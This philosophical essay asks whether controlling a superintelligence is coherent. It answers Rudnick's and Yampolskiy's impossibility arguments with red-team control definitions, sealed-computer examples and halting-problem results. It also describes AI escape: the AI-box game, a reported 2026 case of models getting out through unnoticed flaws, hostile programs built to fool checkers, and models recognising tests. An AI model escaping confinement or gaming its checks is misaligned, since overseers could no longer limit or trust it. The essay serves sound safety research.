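By "essentially", Rudnick means that a superintelligence is smarter than all humans in every possible world. He compares this to Socrates, who could not have existed without being human. His argument needs only the weaker claim that anything that counts as a superintelligence is smarter than every human, which is true by definition. Similarly, nobody can be a married bachelor, even though any particular bachelor could have married. The weaker claim therefore holds even though a superintelligent machine could have turned out stupid if its makers had given it less memory.

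The step from "humans" to "at least one human" is less well supported. I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "any man however clever", and Bostrom compares a superintelligence with the best human minds, so both compare the machine with individuals. People would normally control an AI as a group, using computers, and a group can often limit something that none of its members could limit alone. Neither definition implies that a superintelligence is smarter than a thousand people working together. Rudnick could fix this by adding that requirement, though fewer machines would then count as superintelligences.

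### The fungus that controls ants

Most of the dispute is about the claim that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence (the equal-intelligence premise). Rudnick holds this premise but rejects the general rule that nothing can limit something more intelligent than itself. His counterexample is *Ophiocordyceps*, a parasitic fungus that is less intelligent than the ant it infects but controls the ant until the ant dies. The infected ant bites down on a leaf high in a tree, and the fungus later grows out of its body and infects more ants. Rudnick cites a study that found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains. He takes this to suggest that the fungus moves the ant's body directly without changing what the ant wants, which would make it a case of what Bostrom calls capability control.

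Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences. The ant isn't one, so the fungus is no longer a counterexample. A critic would need a case of something less intelligent limiting a superintelligence, but no superintelligences existed when Rudnick wrote.

### Whether he argues for the restriction

Rudnick rightly calls the restricted premise weaker than the general rule, since it covers fewer cases. But the general rule would have been a reason to believe the restricted premise, and once he gives up the rule, he needs another reason. Without one, the premise comes very close to assuming the conclusion, and anybody who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise too. No human is as intelligent as a superintelligence, so the equal-intelligence premise, applied to humans, amounts to the claim that no human can limit a superintelligence.

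The definition of superintelligence does not support this argument. A married bachelor is a contradiction because "bachelor" means an unmarried man, but Bostrom's definition describes how well an AI performs in cognitive domains and includes nothing about who or what could limit it.

Rudnick acknowledges that "a true answer" to why superintelligences should differ from ants in this respect "is unknown". He suggests that there might be a threshold, just as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power, but a threshold that might exist is weak support for a claim about all possible worlds.

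Rudnick also cites an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box, and another person played its gatekeeper. They communicated only by text, and the gatekeeper would get $10 for not letting him out. Yudkowsky played twice, got out both times and has not explained how. Rudnick concludes that a superintelligence could almost certainly do the same. Two games are weak evidence, and they concern only boxes that a gatekeeper can open. Rudnick also says that his argument needs no investigation of the world, so it is odd that he relies on an experiment.

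Rudnick argues for the restriction mainly by comparing control to a game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level at chess and Go within 24 hours. Nobody can beat it in a fair game without being at least as good at chess. He admits that a person might win by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had only minutes, or by getting help from a more powerful computer, but he excludes both as cheating.

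But Rudnick says the only rules in the contest over control are the laws of physics, and neither of these advantages breaks them. The people who build an AI can choose how fast its computer runs and what it is connected to before the AI acts. The starting position matters in chess too, where a beginner who has learned to checkmate with a king and queen can do it against a lone king, even if AlphaZero is moving that king.

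Rudnick could reply that nobody knows how to put a superintelligence in such a weak position, or that people would overlook its best moves. That may well be true, and it would be a serious reason not to build one. But it is a claim about what people know and how computers work, and it needs evidence. Rudnick's arguments for the restriction could therefore show at most that humans would probably lose, not that they would lose in every possible world.

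### Limits that last only while the AI agrees

Humans might be able to limit an AI while it is still no smarter than they are. The limit might survive as the AI improves itself because, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, even an AI that can rewrite any part of itself need not want to become hostile. In their example, Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want people to die and would have known that the pill would probably make him a killer. They think most minds able to modify themselves would probably keep their goals for the same reason.

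A superintelligence might also agree to a limit. Rudnick imagines people running a human mind on a computer fast enough to make it superintelligent. Logically, they could ask it not to harm humans, and it could comply. It might be as unlikely to listen as we are to take suggestions from an ant, but a single possible case would refute the equal-intelligence premise.

Rudnick answers both objections by changing "limits" to "significantly limits". A limit is significant only if it would not exist without human intervention and lasts as long as the superintelligence does. The first condition excludes the speed of light, which prevents any AI from affecting very distant places whatever its makers do. The second, he says, excludes goals and agreements, because people can't know that they will last. A superintelligence could withdraw its consent at any time. Brain damage could have changed Gandhi's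 moral judgements, and a cosmic ray could flip a bit in a computer's memory and change an AI's goals.

This shows that the limit might not last, but to prove a logical impossibility, Rudnick has to show that it could not last. Suppose in some possible world no cosmic ray hits the wrong part of the memory, and the AI keeps the goal people gave it until it stops running. By his own definition, the people in that world have significantly limited a superintelligence, whether or not they could have known it in advance. He could reply that a limit is significant only if nothing could end it, but then nobody controls anything. He allows that an even more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, but a cosmic ray could end that control too.

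Neither Rudnick nor Redwood Research would count a limit as control if it holds only while the AI wants it to. Gandhi's pill and the agreeable superintelligence may refute Rudnick's premise, but they are examples of alignment. So defending the test-based definition requires an example of a superintelligence that humans limit whether or not it agrees.

### Kurzweil, Dennett and Dyson

Of the writers Rudnick counts as allies, Kurzweil comes closest to his view. Kurzweil described a safeguard for tiny self-copying machines and said it works only because the machines are unintelligent. Intelligent entities, he wrote in a line that Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote, "have the cleverness to easily overcome such barriers". He said this was true by definition, so he may well have been claiming more than that control would be very difficult. But he gave no definition of intelligence from which this follows,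 and if it did follow, no prison could hold an intelligent person. He also thought people might still influence a superior intelligence they could not contain, and he expected AI to reflect its makers' values because he thought people would merge with it.

In the passage Rudnick quotes, Dennett argues that an AI that broke a contract would face no "penalty for promise breaking", because it could keep copies of itself in many places and nobody could imprison or kill it. Rudnick says this implies that superintelligences are uncontrollable, but it shows only that people could not deter an AI by threatening to punish it. The safety measures in Redwood's definition are meant to prevent harm, and whether an AI manages to store copies of itself elsewhere depends partly on how well they work.

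George Dyson, a historian of technology, proposed a law that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. He accepted that people can build things they don't understand, but thought that our relationship with such an AI would always be "a matter of faith". Rudnick thinks Dyson would probably agree with him, since the law seems to imply that nobody could control such an AI. That follows only if controlling something requires understanding it, and the fungus controls ants without understanding them. The word "faith" suggests a different worry, that people would have no good evidence that their safety measures work, though the measures might still work.

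### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot have both complete control over an AI and complete safety from it. He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
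| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop |
| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

With each row down the table, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger decides less. Under explicit control, people's own orders put them in danger, because those orders may be foolish, contradictory or malicious. Delegated control puts the AI in charge.

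Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that these improved people would not be us. An AI that served their wishes would conflict with people as they are now, and end up either forcing its values on them or replacing them. He adds that an ideal advisor must have different values from ours, or it would not be very useful. This is a mistake, since a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants, his recovery, and still give him useful advice because she knows more medicine.

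He says much less about implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. A reader of von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper objected that the summary offers no support for the claim that nothing between the two extremes could work. The paper itself offers little more. Some compromises might succeed even if none comes with a guarantee. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought that the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. Several of those results concern whether anyone can predict or verify what an AI will do, which is a separate question from whether controlling it is a contradiction.

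### An order that an AI can neither obey nor disobey

Yampolskiy also gives a purely logical argument against explicit control. If someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!", the AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. He models this on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

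The order "Disobey!" can be obeyed on an ordinary reading. A sergeant who shouts it might mean that the recruits should ignore whatever he says next, which they could easily do. The order is paradoxical only if it refers to itself, as in "Disobey this order". Obeying that order means disobeying it, so the AI obeys if and only if it doesn't obey.

Yampolskiy contrasts this with an order that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". An AI given this order fails to carry it out, which isn't paradoxical. But the example is enough to show that no AI can obey every order anyone could give. The paradox also shows that for some orders we can't even say consistently whether the AI obeyed.

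Neither example depends on how intelligent the AI is. If the paradox made an AI uncontrollable, it would also make a soldier uncontrollable, or any simple program said to obey every typed command. Yet Yampolskiy himself describes a tic-tac-toe program as "in every sense fully controllable".

A well-known puzzle describes a village barber who shaves all the men who don't shave themselves, and no others. He can't exist, because he would shave himself if and only if he didn't. But a village can still have a barber who doesn't fit that description. Similarly, an AI could obey every order about where the car should go and when it should stop, because none of those orders is about obedience.

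Yampolskiy often states his result cautiously. He sets out to show that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". In a shorter version of the argument, Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he concludes that "full safe explicit control" is impossible. The paradox does not affect Redwood's definition, which allows some chance of failure and does not require obedience. An AI that ignored every order could still be under control in that sense, as long as it could not cause any of the outcomes people want to prevent.

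Elsewhere in the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists. One of his reasons is a version of Rudnick's equal-intelligence premise, that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as smart as it is. People would then first need a controlled system that smart, which would need its own controller, and so on without end. In support, he says there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. That is a reason for doubt but not a proof. He also puts the burden of proof on those who say control is possible.

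### A superintelligence with no outputs

Mathematicians can show that a set of axioms is consistent by describing something that satisfies all of them. A defender of the test-based definition can use the same method, because a concept is coherent if some possible case satisfies it.

If a superintelligent program runs on a sealed computer with no outputs, nobody sees its results and nothing it computes affects the world outside. Whatever strategy the AI chooses, the chance that the deployment leads to an unacceptable outcome is zero, so the deployment satisfies the outcome limit.

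The program is still a superintelligence, because an agent can have an ability it is unable to use. A chess champion in a locked cell is still better at chess than her guards. The case also meets both of Rudnick's conditions for a significant limit, since humans built the computer without outputs and the limit lasts as long as the AI does. The humans have limited something more intelligent than themselves without its consent, so the equal-intelligence premise is false in that world.

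Rudnick would probably reply that a true superintelligence would get out, because he writes that it will think of ways to escape that people can't hope to anticipate. This is a reasonable fear about real computers, which draw power, give off heat and need people to maintain them. But the idea of a confined superintelligence is not contradictory, because even a brilliant planner may have no means of carrying out a plan.

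Rudnick accepts this about the speed of light. A superintelligence that started running two light years from Earth could not affect anyone here for two years, whatever it thought of. If the developer cares only about harm on Earth during the first year, that deployment meets the outcome limit under known physics.

### From logic to fact

The sealed computer is useless, so it fails the usefulness floor in the full definition. A critic would be right that this makes the example too easy. The critic could also say that nobody ever doubted that people can control a superintelligence if they get nothing from it, but Rudnick's argument implies that they can't.

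A defender can give a slightly harder example, in which people choose a large number and ask the AI for its prime factors. A simple program multiplies the numbers the AI gives, checks that they are prime, and shows only the correct answer, in a fixed form and at a fixed time. Since every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, the AI can choose only whether to answer. If the answer is harmless, people get something they couldn't have worked out for themselves, and the AI can't use it to cause any of the outcomes they fear. Both conditions hold, provided the usefulness floor is low.

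The AI in this example is heavily restricted and still outperforms people at factoring, contrary to Yampolskiy's claim that "unrestricted intelligence cannot be controlled and restricted intelligence cannot outperform". He accepts that people can make narrow AI safe, because it has a finite set of choices, but the superintelligence in this example has a finite set of choices too.

His remark is much more plausible for work such as running a company, where many decisions could be acceptable and no simple program can check them. More useful work usually requires more freedom, which gives an AI more strategies. Whether people can get enough from a superintelligence to make it worth building, while keeping the risk within the limit, depends on how soon useful work gives it dangerous options and how well they can check what it produces. These are questions of fact that defining superintelligence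 does not settle.

A controlled and useful superintelligence may turn out to be impossible, but the phrase would still make sense, just as we understand "a person who runs a mile in one minute" even though the human body can't do it. Yampolskiy himself suggests that people could find an equilibrium in which they trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. Setting a minimum level of usefulness and a limit on risk is one way to state that trade-off.

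### Limiting outcomes and controlling an agent

A critic can still answer that the sealed computer is harmless but not controlled. A jailer who locks up a composer limits what she can do, but he doesn't control her music. Both critics sometimes have this fuller idea of control in mind. Rudnick introduces the control problem as a question of how humans could control an AI arbitrarily, and Yampolskiy says being in control means having the final say in what the system does.

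This is a fair point about the word "control", but it does not fix Rudnick's argument. His argument counts any significant limit on a superintelligence as control, and the makers of the sealed computer impose such a limit. If he now says that control requires the power to make the AI do whatever people choose, he needs the new premise that only an equal or greater intelligence could have that power over a superintelligence. An AI that willingly carried out every order that isn't paradoxical or impossible would be a counterexample. He could repeat that its willingness might not last, but he would have to show that it could not last.

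A stronger objection than contradiction is that Redwood's definition of control describes something other than what the critic means by the word. Pointing to a sealed computer does not answer this objection.

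## What undecidability and unpredictability show about tested control

Several of the impossibility results that Yampolskiy collects suggest that people might never be able to tell whether a superintelligence was controlled, even if controlling one is possible. Unlike Rudnick's argument, the strongest of these results are theorems, drawn from the theory of computation, so a defender of the test-based definition has to accept them. She can still ask whether they apply to control in Redwood's sense, which limits the probability of certain outcomes for one deployment over a set period.

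### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Watching a program can show that it stops, but one that has been running for a week may be about to stop or may never stop. The problem of determining whether a given program will stop on a given input is called the halting problem. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can always answer this question correctly in finite time for every program and input. Alonzo Church reached the same result independently.

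The proof begins by assuming that the procedure exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. The program runs for ever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs for ever". Either answer is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure is always right. The argument resembles the "Disobey!" paradox, but here the contradiction proves that the procedure can't exist.

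A question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Whether a program eventually stops is undecidable in this sense, but people can often find out for a particular program. In 2021, the longest known run of any five-state program that eventually stops (a program for a very simple kind of computer) was 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state programs seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, proved that no five-state program that stops runs for longer. They needed separate arguments for the hardest cases, and Turing's theorem implies that no fixed set of arguments will settle the question for every larger program.

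### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. They suppose that such a procedure exists, then describe a program that runs another program and does something harmful if that other program finishes. The combined program does harm exactly when the other program stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

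Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. But their definition of containment is very demanding, because a control strategy must stop the AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act in all other cases. Without the second requirement, never letting the AI act would solve the problem. Strategies that block everything harmful and a good deal that is harmless fail this definition, but Redwood's definition permits them as long as the deployment remains useful enough.

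The theorem is also about what a program *will* do, whereas control depends on what it *could* bring about. If a program runs on a sealed computer and its harmful step has no effect outside, nobody needs to know whether it will ever reach that step. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI has a working harmful operation, which safety measures are supposed to remove.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. The reply points out that engineers check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute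 every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software behaves correctly, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think people who want help with epidemics or poverty can't restrict an AI so tightly. CSER admits that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice. The remaining disagreement is about engineering, and the theorem doesn't settle it. Developers also have an option that neither side discusses at length, which is to leave the AI complex but make the safety measures around it simple enough to verify, like the small program that checks a superintelligence's prime factors.

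The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, argued that containment is impossible in principle. The published 2021 version makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. It argues only that "total containment" is impossible in principle, and adds that the best case in practice is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. Redwood's definition allows such a rate, since its limit on risk need not be zero. But a checker's error rate is usually an average over many programs, and a hostile AI would look for a program that the checker is likely to misjudge.

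### Violations can be confirmed, compliance often cannot

Pérez-Acle (2026) made the limits of checking more exact in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, which describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper may study the code for as long as he likes, but he has to back each verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

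If a program breaks the rule by opening the safe, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate of the violation, which anyone can check by running the program that far. Not every compliant program has a certificate of compliance. Some programs search for the solution to a puzzle and open the safe only if they find it, so they comply exactly when the search never ends. If every compliant program had a certificate that could be checked, someone could settle the halting problem by looking for both kinds of certificate at once, because one of them would eventually turn up. So no checking procedure can confirm every compliant program, though running a program for long enough will expose any violation.

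Many safe programs are still easy to certify, including any that contain no instruction to open the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program will fail to certify infinitely many safe ones, and he shows how to construct one of them. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and opens the safe only if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so a reliable rulebook never certifies it. The program therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is safe. He built such a program for each of four reliable checkers, and no checker certified the program built for it.

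Two other rules are harder to check, because no procedure can confirm every compliant program or every violation. The first requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. Outputs that agree so far may differ later, and one that lags behind the other may only be slow. The second requires that every customer eventually get an answer. No finite record covers all future customers or shows that a waiting customer will wait forever. An entry such as "the AI leaks a secret" on a developer's list of unacceptable outcomes therefore needs a deadline and an exact description of what counts as a leak.

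### A program that passes every test

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes; for example, 8 is 3 + 5. Nobody has proved it, and computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe only if it finds an exception. The program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program.

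The program passed every test he ran, from ten steps to a million. In the longest test, it checked every even number up to about two million. To make sure the tests could catch a failure, he also tested a program built on the false claim that every square is below one million, and they caught it at step 1,001. No test of a fixed length can expose a program that acts only after the test ends.

Under Redwood's definition, the Goldbach program is much less troubling. Suppose it runs for a year on a machine that checks a billion even numbers a second. The machine would need about 63 years to get through the range that other people have already searched, so the safe will stay shut this year whether or not the conjecture is true. A thousand machines sharing the work would finish that range in a little over three weeks. Whether the developer can be certain that the safe will stay shut therefore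 depends on the hardware and the period, and the definition requires her to specify both.

Her confidence in this case comes from knowing what the program does and what mathematicians have already checked, not from the clean test record. With a program that started at 4 × 10¹⁸, she would have neither certainty nor a useful failure rate, and she would do better to make sure the safe stays locked whatever the program finds.

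### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes all of these rules decidable. If a rule covers only the first million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for a million steps and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who is always right can't be much faster than this. Otherwise, a program could run the gatekeeper's procedure on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

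He tried this on eight checkers, with a hostile program written for each one at eight different time limits. The checker that ran the program for the whole period was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the period and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. A fast check can still be reliable if the checker is allowed to answer "don't know".

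Any real computer has finite memory, so in principle people can settle any question about what it will do. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states. If it hasn't opened the safe after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it is in a loop and will never open the safe. But a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to run that many steps.

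The test-based definition covers one deployment over a finite period, in which the AI can produce only a finite number of outputs. The theorems therefore do not make it undecidable whether the deployment is under control. But an AI that writes a single message of 1,000 characters, drawn from a set of 100 symbols, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages to choose from, and nobody can simulate how the people who read them will react. Exhaustive checking is impossible in practice, and would be even if Turing's theorem were false, so developers use red teams instead.

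### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all his obligations without sorting every program correctly, as long as he has a checkable list that contains every program he must admit and none that he must refuse. The gatekeeper may turn away any program not on the list, safe or not. Engineers already work this way. One part of the Linux operating system accepts only extension programs it can prove safe, so it rejects many harmless ones.

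This result matches the structure of the full definition of control, which sets a strict limit on bad outcomes and a minimum level of usefulness. With a cautious list, people give up some useful work. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on machines simple enough to classify exactly, using the crudest possible list, which admits only machines that contain no forbidden operation. The list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A less crude list would admit more of the safe machines, because machines this small can be sorted exactly.

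The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable list exists for the work people want from a powerful AI. His proven example is a set of programs that do nothing except return a number. He also notes that a gatekeeper can let an uncertified program run and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. He describes the guarantees of AI control protocols of the kind Redwood studies as "empirical, not universal", and Redwood describes them the same way.

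### Random programs and hostile ones

The theorems concern the worst case, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often short safety tests fail on ordinary programs. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 11 different lengths, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of the greatest length, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical".

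This is reassuring for most software but not for AI control, because a hostile AI would look for the rare program that waits. A developer who tested a random sample of programs could measure a tiny error rate and still learn almost nothing about the risk from one that a hostile AI chose. This is a good reason to have a red team choose the attacks.

A gatekeeper can't avoid undecidability by making random choices either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on *every* program, someone could turn it into one that is always right, which is impossible. The test-based definition therefore avoids the problem mainly because it concerns one deployment with an end date, and tolerating some error would not be enough.

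### A tower of supervisors

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) claims a broader result, mainly about AI that rewrites itself. He accepts that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search might take impossibly long. But he proves that under certain conditions no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will change its safety status.

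Gumbau Mezquita argues against relying on a second AI to supervise the first, because a weaker supervisor would miss some of what the first AI does, while one strong enough to see everything would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor. Adding more supervisors still leaves the top one uncertified.

The proof assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself. He argues that a supervisor must be able to represent anything the AI might do, and so must be able to run any computation. But being able to run any computation doesn't require the supervisor to change. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory without altering its own design. People could freeze the supervisor, and by his own account a certificate can last for a system that has stopped changing. That would end the regress, though people would still have to look for mistakes the frozen supervisor might make.

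He also concludes that each particular supervisor's reliability is undecidable, but his theorem implies only that no procedure gives the right answer about every possible supervisor. CSER objected to the same step from all cases to one in the argument from halting. It is possible to prove things about a particular supervisor, especially if its makers designed it to allow such proofs.

The proof also assumes that a program that never answers is unsafe, but a silent AI easily meets Redwood's limit on bad outcomes. As written, the theorem therefore doesn't cover rules of the form "never do X", which silent programs always obey. Rice's theorem covers most of these rules. It shows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it obeys a rule about input-output behaviour that some programs obey and others break.

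In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed building only AIs that are certain to halt, so that people could check them. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this permits a separate check of each finite system but no single check that covers all of them. The test-based definition needs only the separate checks. But an AI that rewrites itself keeps becoming a different system, so its developer would need to check every new version and keep it idle until the check was complete.

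### Programs built to pass the tests

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no bounded test suite can be trusted across an AI's successive versions. Suppose testers try the inputs 0 to 100 on the first version, 0 to 101 on the second, and so on. He describes a series of programs in which each version behaves perfectly on the inputs in its own test and badly on every other input, so every version passes even though none is safe. He proves that such a series exists for any testing plan that accepts a program when all its tested behaviour is correct.

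The construction works because the testers' plan is known in advance. One unannounced test on an input outside the plan would expose any of these programs. A subtler program might misbehave on only one input in a million, and random testing would probably miss it. Still, if a random sample shows no failures, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often such failures will occur in similar use, with the same statistics that apply to red-team trials. Gumbau Mezquita disregards frequency and counts a program as unsafe if it would misbehave on any input at all, even one that nobody ever gives it.

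His tests also judge an AI by how it behaves, which makes them tests of alignment, as his title suggests. A model that can recognise a test is much like a program whose maker has seen the testers' plan. In a control evaluation, the red team supplies the bad behaviour, so an AI can't pass by behaving well on the tested inputs. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for behavioural tests of alignment than for tests of control. Control evaluations can still miss an attack that nobody tried, but they already had that problem.

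### Foreseeing the winner without the moves

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues from intelligence instead of computation. He claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. If a person could predict all its decisions, he reasons, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

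The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who said in 1993 that authors trying to imagine such a future "felt an opaque wall across the future". Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* has a chess version of it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves.

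Yampolskiy's proof has a gap, because a person might predict a chess program's moves by a slow, unintelligent method. She could work through the program's code with pencil and paper and, after a very long time, arrive at the move it made in a second, without becoming a great chess player. But the conclusion is surely right about anyone who has to predict the moves in time for the prediction to matter.

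The usual reply is that people can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a game. He can't predict the moves, but he knows that Kasparov wants to win and is good enough to do so. If a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Yampolskiy accepts the general point, writing that unpredictability doesn't rule out better-than-chance statistical prediction.

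This answers the claim that nothing about a smarter agent is predictable, but it helps little with control. The passenger expects to arrive because the driver wants to take him there. By the same reasoning, we should expect a stronger opponent to win. A developer who knew only that an AI was very capable and wanted to escape should expect it to escape.

To control an AI, a person needs a prediction that doesn't depend on what the AI wants. Arbital observes that a beginner who can't predict a strong chess program's moves still knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. Yampolskiy himself quotes the argument that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. In both cases, a person can rule out an outcome because they know what means the agent has.

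A developer can be wrong about what an AI is able to do. In July 2026, OpenAI thought it knew what its models could reach, until they got out through flaws nobody had noticed. Unlike chess, a computer network has no short, complete list of rules. So unpredictable moves don't make control meaningless or impossible, but a developer has to justify her belief about what the AI can do without relying on her ability to guess its plans.

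### Safety without an end date

The theorems undermine the common inference from "nothing has gone wrong so far" to "nothing ever will". If a rule has no time limit, a clean record of any length can't by itself show that a program will always follow it, because a program that will never break the rule and one that hasn't broken it yet can produce the same record. The Goldbach program shows that more testing of the same kind doesn't help. A developer who claims that a system will stay safe indefinitely needs an argument about how the system works.

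Yampolskiy has compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. The comparison fits a promise that an AI will stay safe forever while it keeps learning and changing. It fits Redwood's definition much less well, because a claim about control can be limited to one deployment over one year. Such a claim is like a clock that needs winding every week, which physics allows even though it rules out a clock that runs forever without a source of energy. People can make a new claim when the year ends.

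They would have to tighten the limit each time, however, because a fixed yearly risk adds up. If a company renews a deployment every year and accepts an independent 1% risk of catastrophe each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches about one half after 70 years. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for an AI that proposes changes to itself indefinitely, each of which a safety check accepts or rejects. To keep the total risk bounded, the chances of wrongly accepting a dangerous change must have a finite sum. To keep getting better, the system must also go on accepting improvements indefinitely.

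The company could keep its total risk below 1% for ever by allowing 0.5% in the first year and halving the limit each year after that. By the tenth year the limit would be about 0.001%. If the company relied only on clean trials, and each trial rehearsed the whole year, it would need about 300,000 of them that year and about 300 million by the twentieth. Lowering the limit more slowly would delay this growth, but the limit would still have to shrink towards zero, and at some point the company would need proofs or physical limits in place of trials.

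An end date is also of little use unless people can act on it. If a hospital system can no longer work without the AI by the end of the year, the deployment will continue past that date. The company would then be accepting an open-ended risk based on a test that covered only one year. To prevent this, it has to include "we can no longer switch the AI off" among the outcomes it tests for.

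## Whether the definition still means anything for systems that outmatch their testers

Even a one-day deployment needs a red team whose best attack is at least as good as the AI's. People can hope to assemble such a team for an AI about as capable as they are, but for a superintelligence, every available red team would probably fail this coverage condition. A critic can conclude that the definition is empty for the systems people most fear, because nobody could find out whether it applies to one of them.

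### What "hollow" could mean

The critic may mean that calling a superintelligence "controlled" is meaningless, that it is meaningful but nobody can check whether it is true, or that it is almost certainly false for any deployment worth having.

Someone who shares Bridgman's strict view might say that "controlled" has no meaning for systems that outmatch their testers. If it means that the safety measures have withstood a red team at least as good as the AI, and no such team exists, a superintelligence is neither controlled nor uncontrolled. A strict definition that named a particular team would be worse, because a superintelligence would count as controlled if, say, five experts failed to get past its safety measures in two weeks, even if it could easily get past them itself.

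On the modest reading, the word still applies, because some cases are clear without a test. A superintelligence on a sealed computer with no outputs is controlled, and one that runs a country's power grid with no safety measures is not, if blackouts count as unacceptable. A critic who says the word is meaningless would have to show that there is no fact about which strategies a superintelligence could carry out. Some cases are borderline for today's models because it is unclear whether they would find a certain attack. There should be fewer such cases for a superintelligence, since the difficulty of finding an attack would hardly matter if it could find almost any attack that exists.

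The complaint that nobody can check whether a deployment is controlled is much stronger. It is right if a test would probably give the same result either way. Suppose a developer thinks a deployment is equally likely to be controlled or uncontrolled. A well-matched red team would defeat 95% of uncontrolled deployments, an outmatched one would defeat only 20%, and neither would ever defeat a controlled one. The chance that the deployment is uncontrolled falls from 50% to about 5% if the well-matched team fails, but only to about 44% if the outmatched team fails.

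If five testers get past the safety measures in two weeks, a superintelligence almost certainly could too, unless they used something it would lack. People can therefore show by testing that a superintelligence is not controlled. To show that it is controlled, they would need evidence beyond testing, such as a proof or a physical limit on what the AI can affect.

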